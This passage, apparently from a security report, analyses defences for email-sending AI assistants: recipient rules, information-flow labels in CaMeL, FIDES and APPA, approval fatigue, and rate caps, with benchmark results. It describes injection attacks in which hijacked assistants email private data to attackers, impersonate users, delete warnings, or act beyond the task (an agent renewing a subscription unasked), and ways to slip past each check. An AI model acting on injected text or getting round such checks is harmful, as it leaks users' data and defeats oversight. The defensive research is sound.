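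Vendors have been moving away from limiting assistants to drafts. Claude could once only draft emails through its Gmail connection, but 9to5Google reported in August 2026 that it could now send replies itself. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes ChatGPT sending a message after the reviewer clicked Allow. Google's Gemini replied to the same reviewer that it could not send email directly but could help with a draft.

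### Recipients chosen in advance

If the assistant must send messages, the software can still restrict who receives them. Maester, a set of automated security tests for Microsoft's cloud services, covers agents built with Copilot Studio. Maester's *AI agents should not send email with AI-controlled inputs* rates it as high severity when AI-generated content can influence an email's recipient, subject or body. It recommends removing email tools from agents that don't need them and giving the others a fixed list of recipients that neither user input nor the model can alter.

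The test's title covers all the inputs, but its remedy fixes only the recipients in advance. If the text were fixed too, the agent could send only form letters. A fixed list of recipients stops Eve completely, and it would have worked for Zenity's agent, which only had to write to employees.

The list doesn't control what the people on it learn, so it wouldn't stop leaks like those in Dong and colleagues' tests. Preventing those leaks requires some check on the data, such as labels that record who may receive it. A message can also leak data through images or link previews even when its only recipient is the user, as happened with Copilot Cowork. Somebody also has to edit the list whenever Dana changes firms or a new client writes.

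### Recipients named by the user

The list can instead change with each request, so that the assistant may write only to people the user has mentioned. To test rules based on this idea, Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each area of *AgentDojo* and had software turn it into fixed rules that checked every tool call. The main rule in each set blocked actions aimed at any address, channel, file or link the user hadn't named. The banking rules also allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history.

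| Area | Attack success, without rules → with rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without rules → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking are small enough to be due to chance. In Slack, the rules stopped every attack but made the assistant nearly useless. A typical task was to summarise an article that Bob had posted and send the summary to the team. The assistant finds the article's address by reading a message, just as it would find an attacker's address, so the rule can't distinguish between the two. Yu and colleagues conclude that no amount of tuning the rule would help.

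This is the best test so far of the claim that a rule tight enough to stop theft by message also stops ordinary messages. But the Slack rules restricted links as well as posts, so some tasks failed when the assistant tried to fetch a page. The office tasks give a lower estimate of what an email assistant would lose, 22.5 percentage points.

Even this rule let some data through. In one travel test, an agent running on Llama 3.3 emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The user wanted an email sent there but hadn't asked for it to include those numbers, and the rule checked only the address.

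### Addresses that have appeared in a header

Requiring the user to name every recipient rules out simple requests like "answer my mail", which name nobody. The Proton product allows such requests under a looser rule, for which its software records where each address appeared. The assistant may write to any address that has appeared in the From, To, Cc or Reply-To line of an email. The software blocks messages to addresses that have appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment, and no instruction to the model can change that. The user can still allow such an address by adding it to a settings file that the assistant can't access.

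The rule costs the user little, since most people an assistant writes to have already taken part in a conversation.

But it leaves the same gap as the address index in *SPILLWAY*, because Eve becomes a correspondent by sending one email. She also fills in that email's Cc and Reply-To lines, so she could get other addresses accepted the same way.

Yu and colleagues warn of an equivalent trick in banking. If a policy trusts everyone in the transaction history, an attacker can become a trusted payee by sending the user a small unrequested payment. They suggest considering who paid whom, how recently, or whether the user confirmed the payee.

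For email, the matching change would be to allow sending only to addresses the user has already written to. The software would then refuse to email Eve, but it would also refuse to email Dana at her new firm and anyone writing to the company for the first time. A patient attacker could get past this limit by asking a harmless question, waiting for the user to answer, and sending the injected text in the next message.

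### Checking what the message says

Companies already scan outgoing email for data such as card numbers, which catches careless leaks. A hijacked assistant can evade these scanners by writing the digits as words or by encoding the data, as the agent did in ShadowLeak.

A model can recognise more disguises than a list of patterns can. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, many of them disguised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. These are good results for code, where a command that sends passwords to an unknown server is nearly always wrong. They would be harder to repeat for the quarterly figures, because a scanner that recognised the figures perfectly would also find them in the email to Dana.

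Scanning incoming mail for injections is no easier when the attacker writes in an ordinary office style. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that got past a filter. It described a procedure for new employees that required someone to collect the messages from every Slack channel and send them to an outside site for an audit.

A proof from November 2026 shows that part of this difficulty will remain however good the checker becomes. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, consider any checker that sees only text, with nothing else to show who wrote which part. Suppose it reads a notice that gives a new address and decides whether to allow messages to that address. Let *p*_L be the probability that it allows the address when a legitimate contact wrote the notice, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker did. Then

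*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

Here *P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of everything the checker reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The bound holds because the checker allows the address with a probability *g*(*t*), between 0 and 1, that depends only on the text *t*. So *p*_L and *p*_A are averages of *g* over two distributions, and two such averages can't differ by more than the distance between the distributions.

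If the distance is 0.1, for example, a checker that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If attackers write notices exactly as real contacts do, the distance is 0 and the checker accepts forged notices as often as genuine ones. A better model can get closer to this limit but not past it.

Real forgeries often contain mistakes, so they usually differ from genuine letters in ways that make checking useful. Commands addressed to an AI are especially easy to spot, since genuine letters rarely contain them. False data presented as ordinary fact is harder to spot. In one of Fei and colleagues' experiments, software summarized a long conversation, and a second program used the summary to decide which payments to permit. The user had stated which account should receive the rent, but the conversation also included an attacker's notice that gave a different account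 as fact. The resulting permissions allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one program and 59% with another. When the programs worked from the user's own words, the permissions never allowed payment to that account.

Keeping the user's words separate works there because the user had stated the account. It doesn't help when the user leaves the detail to a document, for example by saying "send it to Dana" and letting the assistant look up the address. Fei and colleagues prove that the limit still applies in that case unless the software can authenticate the document's source. An ordinary check that an email came from the domain it names wouldn't be enough, because Eve owns her domain, so the company would still have to phone Dana.

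### Asking the user

The user can make that judgment, which gives approval one advantage over any text-only checker. But the user has to notice that there is something to question, and people who see many approval requests stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

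Other research supports this, however. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request hadn't shown what the action would do.

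Careful readers can be misled too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. An approval window for the email to Eve, for example, wouldn't show whether Dana had changed firms. The window also has to be outside the model's control. In the Proton product, the assistant is supposed to show the user each message and then set a marker to record that the user has confirmed it. Considus calls this step "a speed bump and not a wall" because a hijacked assistant could set the marker without the user's confirmation.

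Approval may work better if the software asks less often. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people don't approve everything automatically, though plans may just contain more to object to. An email program that asked only about new recipients would interrupt its user a few times a week, and each question would be about the recipient, which is the detail Eve has to change.

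Anthropic is relying less on user approval. In October 2026 it announced that an automatic check would replace requests for approval by default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's help page for the Gmail connection, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, but only outside this automatic mode.

### Four products under the same limits

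How much a limit reduces an assistant's usefulness depends mostly on whether anyone can identify the recipients of its messages in advance. The table gives a rough judgement of whether four kinds of assistant could still do their jobs under each limit.

| Limit | Internal status bot | Meeting scheduler | Personal inbox assistant | Customer-support agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sending | No | No | Partly | No |
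| Drafts only | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Fixed recipients | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Recipients the user names | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Anyone who has written in | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |

An internal status bot reads project records and posts a weekly update in one company channel. Its developer can hard-code the channel's name and turn off images and link previews, and users will hardly notice. An attacker who hijacks the bot can still make it post something embarrassing or confidential, but only the channel's members will see it. If the channel has no outside guests, these limits almost prevent the bot from leaking data to outsiders. The developer still has to make sure that everyone in the channel is allowed to see everything the bot can read, or else reduce the bot's access.

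A meeting scheduler has to write to people outside the company, often for the first time, so a fixed list of recipients won't work. But its messages can follow a form. The user names the guest, the model picks some free times, and ordinary software writes the invitation. If the scheduler offers three one-hour slots out of 40 in a working week, it has 9,880 possible choices, so a hijacked scheduler could convey at most about 13 bits in each invitation. That is slightly too little to convey any four-digit PIN, but two invitations could convey a six-digit security code.

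The developer can reduce the danger further by letting the scheduler see only when the user is busy, not the appointment details or the inbox. An attacker could then learn little more than the user's free hours, which the scheduler exists to share. But the scheduler could no longer write an agenda or explain why a meeting has to move.

Neither approach suits a personal inbox assistant, because people want it to read everything and write to whoever needs an answer. Having it only write drafts is the strictest limit that preserves most of its usefulness. A developer who wants more automation could let it send email to people the user has written to before and write drafts for everyone else. The email to Eve would then wait for the user, who would have a reason to look at it closely. An attacker the user had already written to would still get through, as would one who had taken over Dana's real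 account. And if the user had just asked the assistant to send Dana the figures, a draft to what looked like her new address might not arouse suspicion.

A customer-support agent's recipients, by contrast, are easy to specify, because it only has to answer the person who wrote in. But that person may be the attacker, and a rule that limits replies to the original sender would still let the agent send them stolen records. Zenity's attacker needed only the agent's replies. Having a person approve each reply would help, but employees would then have to do much of the work that the company bought the agent to do.

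The useful way to limit such an agent is to restrict what it can read. If a customer has logged in, the software can fetch only that customer's records, so a hijacked agent has only information that the customer could already see. An email address alone is weak evidence of identity, so the company would have to ask people who write by email to log in before it discusses their accounts. It would also have to keep internal notes and other customers' cases from the agent, even though those often contain the answer to a new customer's question.

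## Can tracking where data came from decide who may receive it?

A scanner has to recognise the payroll figures in an outgoing email, and a hijacked assistant can disguise them. Information-flow control avoids this problem by tracking what the assistant has read. Software outside the model labels each piece of data with who may read it and how far to trust it, passes those labels on to whatever the assistant writes, and checks them before each action. Encoding the figures in Base64 doesn't help the attacker, because the label depends on where the text came from, not how it looks.

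### Calculating a label

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give a simple way to calculate such labels. A label is a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may read the data and *t* is a trust level, such as trusted or suspicious. If an assistant has read data labelled (*R*, *t*) and then reads something labelled (*R*′, *t*′), its new label is

(*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′)).

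Only people who may read both sources may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted source.

Suppose the company in the accountant example belongs to Ana and her partner Ben. Dana is still the accountant and Eve the attacker. Ana's assistant starts with no restrictions. It reads a payroll file that only Ana and Ben may see, then an email from a stranger.

| Step | Label of what was read | Assistant's label afterwards |
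|---|---|---|
| Start | None | ({Ana, Ben, Dana, Eve}, trusted) |
| Payroll file | ({Ana, Ben}, trusted) | ({Ana, Ben}, trusted) |
| Stranger's email | ({Ana, Ben, Dana, Eve}, suspicious) | ({Ana, Ben}, suspicious) |

Reading the two in the opposite order would give the same final label.

Before the assistant sends a message, the software checks that every recipient is in *R*. Emails to Dana and Eve both fail because neither of them is in {Ana, Ben}. The check does not depend on whether a recipient is an accountant or a thief. An email to Ben passes, unless the sending tool also requires a trusted label.

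If Ana had labelled the file for Dana as well, the email to Dana would go through and the email to Eve would still be blocked. Ordinary mail software can't make that distinction, so a correct label is an improvement. But somebody has to decide in advance that Dana may see the payroll, and keep a record of which address is hers. Eve's email is an attempt to change that record.

APPA checks the label that the assistant would have after a tool call, because checking its current label could miss a leak. One tool in APPA's tests reads a confidential file and emails it in a single step, so the assistant's label before the call would not yet reflect the file's confidentiality.

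### Why reading more never lifts a block

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a message fails the recipient check, nothing the assistant reads afterwards can make it pass. This is because reading something replaces *R* with *R* ∩ *R*′, which can't contain anyone missing from *R*. The trust level can't rise either, because the new level is the minimum of two levels.

This defeats the fake compliance rules and override memos that worked on models in earlier tests. A memo saying Eve is an approved auditor is one more thing the assistant has read, so it can only shrink the set of permitted readers. A true memo about Dana can't expand that set either.

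According to the theorem, a message blocked in this way can go out only after a ruling, a trusted transformation or a trusted relabelling.

A ruling approves one exact message and doesn't change the labels, so approval to send Dana this quarter's figures doesn't let the assistant send her another file, or send the same file to another address. The ruling can come from a person, a fixed rule or a second model, within limits that the organisation running the assistant has set beforehand.

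A trusted transformation is a program that turns restricted data into something more people may read. Ana's company could have one that adds up the payroll and releases only the total to Dana. It could run every quarter without anyone approving the email, if the total is all Dana needs.

Relabelling is for data that nobody has labelled yet. A trusted program works out who may read the data, within a limit set in advance. Relabelling can't add readers to an existing label, so it wouldn't help with the payroll file.

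An assistant can sometimes avoid the problem by reading a suspicious email in a separate branch of the conversation. The branch returns only an answer in a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list. The main conversation can then keep its label if the organisation has decided to trust answers of that form. The answer can still be false, because the attacker's text may have influenced it.

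If the labels are correct, a hijacked assistant can't quietly email the payroll file to Eve. But the email to Dana is also held, and nothing the model reads or writes can release it, so a person or system outside the model has to decide whether to send it. If a person decides, approval fatigue becomes a risk again, and if a second model decides after reading Eve's email, Eve can try to deceive that model too.

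Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, took a similar view of who should release data. Their agent can ask the user once to vouch for an untrusted email, then carry out ten tasks listed in it without separate approvals. They considered a matching option for loosening restrictions on private data but left it out, arguing that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each call separately.

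### How CaMeL and FIDES check recipients

Two earlier systems, both from 2025, also check recipients against labels. Google DeepMind's CaMeL divides the work between two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without seeing the emails. The other reads the emails but has no tools and can only return values for the program to use.

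In their example, the program reads the messages in a channel, has the second model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message. An injected instruction can't add a step to the program, but it can make the second model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore records the sources and permitted readers of every value and checks them at each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an email rule that blocks sending anything derived from private data to a recipient who isn't authorised to read it.

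Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. It stores the text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. In the researchers' tests, FIDES allowed an email if either of two conditions held:

- every recipient was allowed to read the data, and the message contained no untrusted link
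- the planning model had decided to send the email without having read anything untrusted

Under the second condition, the user's request counts as permission to release the data. If Ana asks the assistant to send the figures to Dana, it can email them even though the payroll file's label doesn't include Dana. This is much more convenient than waiting for a ruling.

The rule also seems vulnerable to Eve, because its second condition covers the decision to send but not where the recipient's address came from. Suppose Ana names Dana, and the isolated model looks up Dana's address in the inbox. If it returns the address in Eve's email, the rule would apparently let the email through, because the decision to send still came from Ana's request. Costa and colleagues say a developer can also require the recipient to come from a trusted source. That would stop Eve but, like the stricter recipient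 rules described earlier, it would also block genuine changes of address.

### What the checks cost

On *AgentDojo*, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent with no checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against that agent or FIDES, once the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack. The last column uses OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and the others use GPT-4o.

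| Area | No checks | Checks on an ordinary agent | FIDES | FIDES with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

The ordinary agent lost so much because a single untrusted email lowered the trust level of the whole conversation. FIDES avoided some of this loss by hiding the email in a variable, but that couldn't help when the user wanted the agent to follow a document's instructions, as in many of the banking tasks. FIDES lost less with o1, partly because o1 was better at working with variables. Current models may do better still.

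In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) retested FIDES's policy on *AgentDojo*'s standard GPT-4o agent, without FIDES's own planner. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.0% to 32.2%, and attack success fell from 25.2% to 1.5%. No forbidden tool call went through in the remaining successful attacks, which were either blocked attempts that the benchmark still counted or recommendations in the agent's final answer. The results resemble those in the ordinary-agent column above, so they show how much the policy reduces task completion without hidden variables, but are weak evidence about FIDES as a whole.

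The researchers also wrote a more precise policy that checked each detail of an action separately. After reading untrusted text, the agent could still send a message if the address came from the user's request or another trusted source, such as a record the operator maintains. With this policy, the agent completed 57.3% of ordinary tasks, and 1.7% of attacks succeeded.

CaMeL has the same trade-off. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, the highest rate among the three systems it compared, but completed far fewer tasks than the paper's own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed.

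Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons make the undefended agent look better than it is. They argue that, in practice, an agent without these checks would have to ask a person before every consequential action, while one with labels has to ask only when an action breaks the policy. They therefore counted approvals, and on *AgentDojo* their agent, which knows the policy and plans around it, needed up to 1.9 times fewer than FIDES. This may be the more useful measure for an assistant that sends a lot of email, since the user notices each interruption.

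### APPA's results

Kravchenko and colleagues ran two benchmarks on three models: AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks they designed. In half the runs, a system prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in the data. They didn't use *AgentDojo*, because its attacks no longer work on current models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, resisted every attack in 160 runs of *AgentDojo*'s office tasks.

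No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs in which APPA enforced its policy. If those runs had been independent, this would put the true success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But they repeated the same 44 tasks, so the evidence is weaker.

APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 83% to 98% for an unprotected agent. The difference was small on Bench-Corp, where agents completed 87% to 91% of tasks with APPA's enforcement and 88% to 93% without it. Attacks succeeded in 30% to 38% of the Bench-Corp runs without enforcement.

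Blocking alone would have made the assistant much less useful. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on Bench-Corp fell from 88.0% to 35.0% when the researchers removed the tool that let it use approved remedies, such as requesting a ruling. Without separate branches, the score fell to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case, so the remedies weren't needed to keep the assistant safe. But the researchers had prepared those remedies for tasks they had written themselves, and most companies would have to write their own remedies.

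A smaller test was specifically about who may receive data. APPA withheld all 30 deliveries that the policy didn't authorise and completed 24 of the 30 that it did. The other six failed because the agent answered through the wrong tool or reworded a required acknowledgement. Two configurations based on FIDES withheld all 60 deliveries because their policies didn't specify who could receive each record. These results are better evidence of how much detail a policy needs than of which system is better.

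### Leaks that labels miss

APPA's guarantee assumes that the labels, the tool descriptions and the trusted programs are all correct. If someone mislabels the payroll file as readable by everyone, APPA will let the assistant email it to Eve. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing, so an attacker might learn something from when a permitted message arrives.

Another limit of FIDES is that it controls data the assistant copies into a message, but not what an outsider can work out from which tools the assistant uses and in what order. Costa and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. They say that to stop such leaks, FIDES would have to bar nearly every outward action after the assistant had read something private. That would again impose noninterference, which the email to Dana can't satisfy.

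Garby and colleagues found a similar gap in CaMeL. Suppose a program starts with a public flag set to "rich" and clears it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. A later step can then send an email because the flag is still set, and the email reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would have trouble getting such a program written, since the program comes from the user's request. But with this gap, CaMeL would still fail David C's worst-case test.

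Labels can also get lost when one assistant hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent included text from a database in its request to the next, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in that text then made the second agent also email the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers had not set any recipient rules. Such rules might have caught the email, but they also depend on labels reaching the second agent.

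### Mailboxes that nobody has labelled

So far Ana's payroll file has come with a label, but the emails in an ordinary inbox don't have labels, and nobody is going to label ten years of mail by hand.

APPA treats the permitted readers of unlabelled data as unknown. The assistant can read and work with such data, but if it tries to send a message based on that data, the software blocks the message unless a trusted program can determine who may receive it. In a personal inbox, almost any reply that drew on old mail would therefore have to wait for that decision, much as if the assistant could only write drafts.

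The labels in FIDES's tests were guesses, based on the assumption that the sender and recipients of an email may read it. This would keep other people's mail from Eve, but it would also block many harmless replies. Suppose Dana asks when Ben will be back from holiday, and the answer is in an email from Ben to Ana. Dana's email has the readers {Ana, Dana} and Ben's has {Ana, Ben}. The intersection is {Ana}, so the recipient check stops the assistant from giving Dana the date, even though Ben wouldn't mind. Under its second condition, FIDES could still send the reply if Ana asked for it, but not if the assistant itself decided to reply after reading Dana's email.

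The guess can also be wrong about a single email. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that people may have shared an email more widely than its header shows. In other cases the header includes someone who should not have received the email, such as a colleague copied in by mistake.

A language model could guess the labels from the text, and might well decide that payroll totals may go to the accountant. But the labels were supposed to take that decision away from the model, and an attacker's email could influence its guess. APPA limits the damage by capping the set of recipients a guessed label can allow, though a cap that included everyone Ana corresponds with would also include Eve.

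Long conversations make this harder because each new source can remove permitted readers but never add them. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels from inputs that had no effect on the output. If the assistant reads the payroll file and then writes to Dana about lunch, a cautious system still applies the payroll restriction. *Sightline* reduces this by estimating which inputs affected a tool call. On *AgentDojo* it removed more label creep than any other method tested, and it kept the labels in almost all the cases where attack text had shaped the call. Because it relies on an estimate, it can sometimes drop a label that should have stayed, so some restricted data could still get out.

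Labels are easier to get in a workplace where software already records who can open each document and who belongs to each group. In one Bench-Corp task, whether the assistant could send a project file to two mailing lists depended on such records. But permission to open a file in the company's system doesn't determine whether an outside accountant should receive a copy. A personal inbox has no such records, so Ana would have to decide who may see what, either in advance or one message at a time.

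## What follows from treating a hijacked assistant as an untrusted sender?

Most people will never label their old mail, so they need a simpler default. One option is to treat the assistant as an untrusted sender once it has read anything from outside. Software then checks its outgoing messages as if a stranger with access to the user's account had written them.

A test in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* shows why treating a hijacked assistant as an untrusted sender might be sensible. A user called Michelle wanted only a summary of an email about staff training. The attacker's text falsely quoted her telling a colleague, Priya, that she had set up automatic confirmations. The first two versions of the attack failed, but on the third, the assistant wrote the summary and also emailed Priya in Michelle's name, confirming that her team would attend and asking Priya to mark the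 record as complete.

When an assistant may be following a stranger's instructions, it makes sense to handle its messages the way a company would handle email from an account it suspects an intruder is using. The company would check the emails without relying on the intruder's word, limit how many could go out, and hold back the doubtful ones.

### Permission from outside the model

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applies this view to the frameworks that developers use to build agents. The paper treats the tools and surrounding software as trusted and the model as untrusted, since an attacker's text may have shaped the model's output. It also distinguishes capability gating, which decides which tools an agent has, from per-call authorization, which decides whether a specific call, with its specific details, may go ahead. For example, capability gating may give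 an agent an email tool, but per-call authorization decides whether the agent may use it to write to Eve.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. By default, all three limited which tools an agent could use, but none applied a fixed check to the details of each call before running it. Developers can add such a check themselves.

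Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The call stood in for the output of a hijacked model, and LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a program Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. ScopeGate also refuses tools the operator hasn't listed, amounts above a ceiling, and any call that causes an error.

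ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that learned after each refusal why it had failed. Its fixed rules don't depend on a model's judgement, but such rules can still contain mistakes. In an earlier version, a rule that refused amounts above a limit let through "not a number", a special value computers use for undefined results, because any comparison with that value comes out false.

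These tests involved payments, and only part of the method applies to email. Software can check a recipient against a list as it checks a payout account, and it can count messages as it counts dollars. But it has no similar way to limit what the body of a message reveals.

The list of approved recipients must also come from somewhere the model can't influence, even indirectly. Suppose an assistant maintains the company's address book and reads a notice from Eve that gives her own address as Dana's new one. If the assistant saves that address and the mail software uses the address book as its list of approved recipients, the software will allow messages to Eve.

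Outside checks matter more when an assistant runs on a cheaper model. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the 12 low-cost models attempted the attacker's action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. A company that handles thousands of emails a day has an obvious reason to choose a low-cost model.

### Losing the right to send

A stranger's influence begins when the assistant reads the stranger's text, so the assistant's permission to send messages can be reduced at that point. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets such a limit by allowing an agent at most two of Willison's three conditions for theft in one session: untrusted content, private data and external communication. Meta widens external communication to include actions that change something, such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision,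 such as human approval, or start a new session with an empty context. Meta based the rule partly on an older one from the Chromium browser project, which Willison explains in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Chromium's developers avoid combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges.

In Meta's example, an attacker tries to hijack an assistant called Email-Bot with a spam email. The developer could let Email-Bot read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Another option is to deny it access to private data, but that would make it fairly useless as an email assistant. The third is to let it read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

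Meta also allows an agent to switch between permitted pairs during a session if the switch breaks the path from hostile text to theft. An agent might browse the web without private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Ana's assistant could instead email the payroll file to Ben first, then open the inbox and only write drafts from then on.

A new session would restore the assistant's right to send, but it must carry over nothing from the old one. In Leong's experiment, the attacker's forwarding rule survived in the assistant's memory after the software wiped the conversation. Notes that an assistant writes after reading outside content therefore deserve the same suspicion as the content itself.

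The rule changes little for many email assistants. An inbox assistant reads strangers' mail and private mail as soon as it starts, so it almost immediately loses permission to use the send tool freely. Its developer must then limit it to writing drafts or to a restricted set of recipients, with the drawbacks of either limit. Meta acknowledges that the rule will fit some popular uses badly, such as background tasks in which asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

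### Caps and delays

A hijacked assistant that can still send messages can leak a lot of data. Zenity estimated that its agent could leak about 100 customer records at a time. A limit of five outside messages a day would let a thief take about 500 records on the first day instead of a whole database. The same limit would not protect the quarterly figures, because they fit in one message.

The mail software can also delay delivery. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent by the worst thing it can complete before someone or something else makes an independent decision. For an assistant that sends email immediately, this could be disclosing any file it can read, which OpenAI points out can't always be undone. If the software holds each message for 15 minutes, there is still time to stop it.

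The delay helps only if a check happens during it. Software could check the waiting messages together, since 40 emails with the same strange paragraph are easier to notice than one. The user could also get a notice, but it should come through a channel the assistant can't alter, such as a separate phone app. Marvin's attacker told it to delete the evidence, and a hijacked assistant could also delete a warning from the inbox.

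Stopping the assistant may not stop its messages. OpenAI warns that ending an agent's task doesn't necessarily cancel access the agent has already passed to another service. A stop button for an email assistant would therefore also have to clear any queued messages.

### A worker who will sometimes be deceived

Companies already place limits like these on people, and OpenAI drew on this in March 2026 when it compared AI agents to customer-service staff. These workers talk to outsiders all day, some of whom lie about a missing refund or make threats. The employer expects some lies to succeed, so it relies on refund caps and phishing warnings as well as the workers' judgement.

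OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a human in the agent's position, then building those for the agent. For example, a new employee who handles email might have no access to payroll and might need a manager's approval before sending a client list outside the company. Both controls would still apply if someone tricked the employee.

Critics object that people and models fail in different ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* criticized an earlier version of the comparison, in which OpenAI likened prompt injection to scams when discussing its Atlas browser. The article argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and that people can learn to resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. It adds that calling prompt injection a kind of scam shifts responsibility to users.

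In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan call the models of that time far more gullible than people. If a customer at a drive-through orders a cheeseburger and asks for the cash drawer too, the worker won't hand it over. Workers draw on instinct, experience with other people and workplace training, and they will usually stop and ask the boss if something feels wrong, whereas a model tends to make the decision itself.

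Scale and repetition may matter more than gullibility. Suppose an attacker has 100 versions of a scam email, each of which would fool 1% of clerks. Now suppose one version always fools a certain AI assistant and the other 99 never do. The average is still 1%, but the attacker can test all 100 on a private copy of the assistant, then send everybody the version that works.

Real models are less predictable than this, because their answers vary and depend on what else they have read. The repetition also helps defenders, because a vendor can update every copy of an assistant at once, while a company has to train its clerks one at a time.

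OpenAI's best reply is that its comparison is about the limits, which have to work even when the deception succeeds. OpenAI also concedes part of the criticism in its August guide, where it writes that agents act "at software speed" and might go ahead where a person or an ordinary program would stop. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and ordinary software would stop because renewals aren't in its rules. But the agent may decide that renewing it will help with the invoices and try to pay.

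The reply is convincing but incomplete. Schneier and Raghavan similarly recommend a narrowly trained agent that passes anything unusual to a manager. But a limit that suits one worker can be far too loose for software. If a clerk serves 40 customers a day and may refund each up to $50, lying customers can cost the company at most $2,000 a day. An agent with the same cap and 20,000 conversations a day could cost it $1 million. The company also needs a limit on the total, which for email means counting messages across all its assistants.

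The Decoder's complaint about responsibility still partly holds. Fixed limits take some of the burden off users, but OpenAI says whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. A business as small as Ana's probably has nobody who could set or test those limits.

### What a recipient can learn from the sender's address

When a message gets past the sender's checks, the recipient has much less to go on. Mail providers use three linked standards to detect forged senders. SPF lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that the recipient's mail software can verify. Either check can pass for a domain other than the one people see in the From line, so DMARC requires the two domains to match. It also lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

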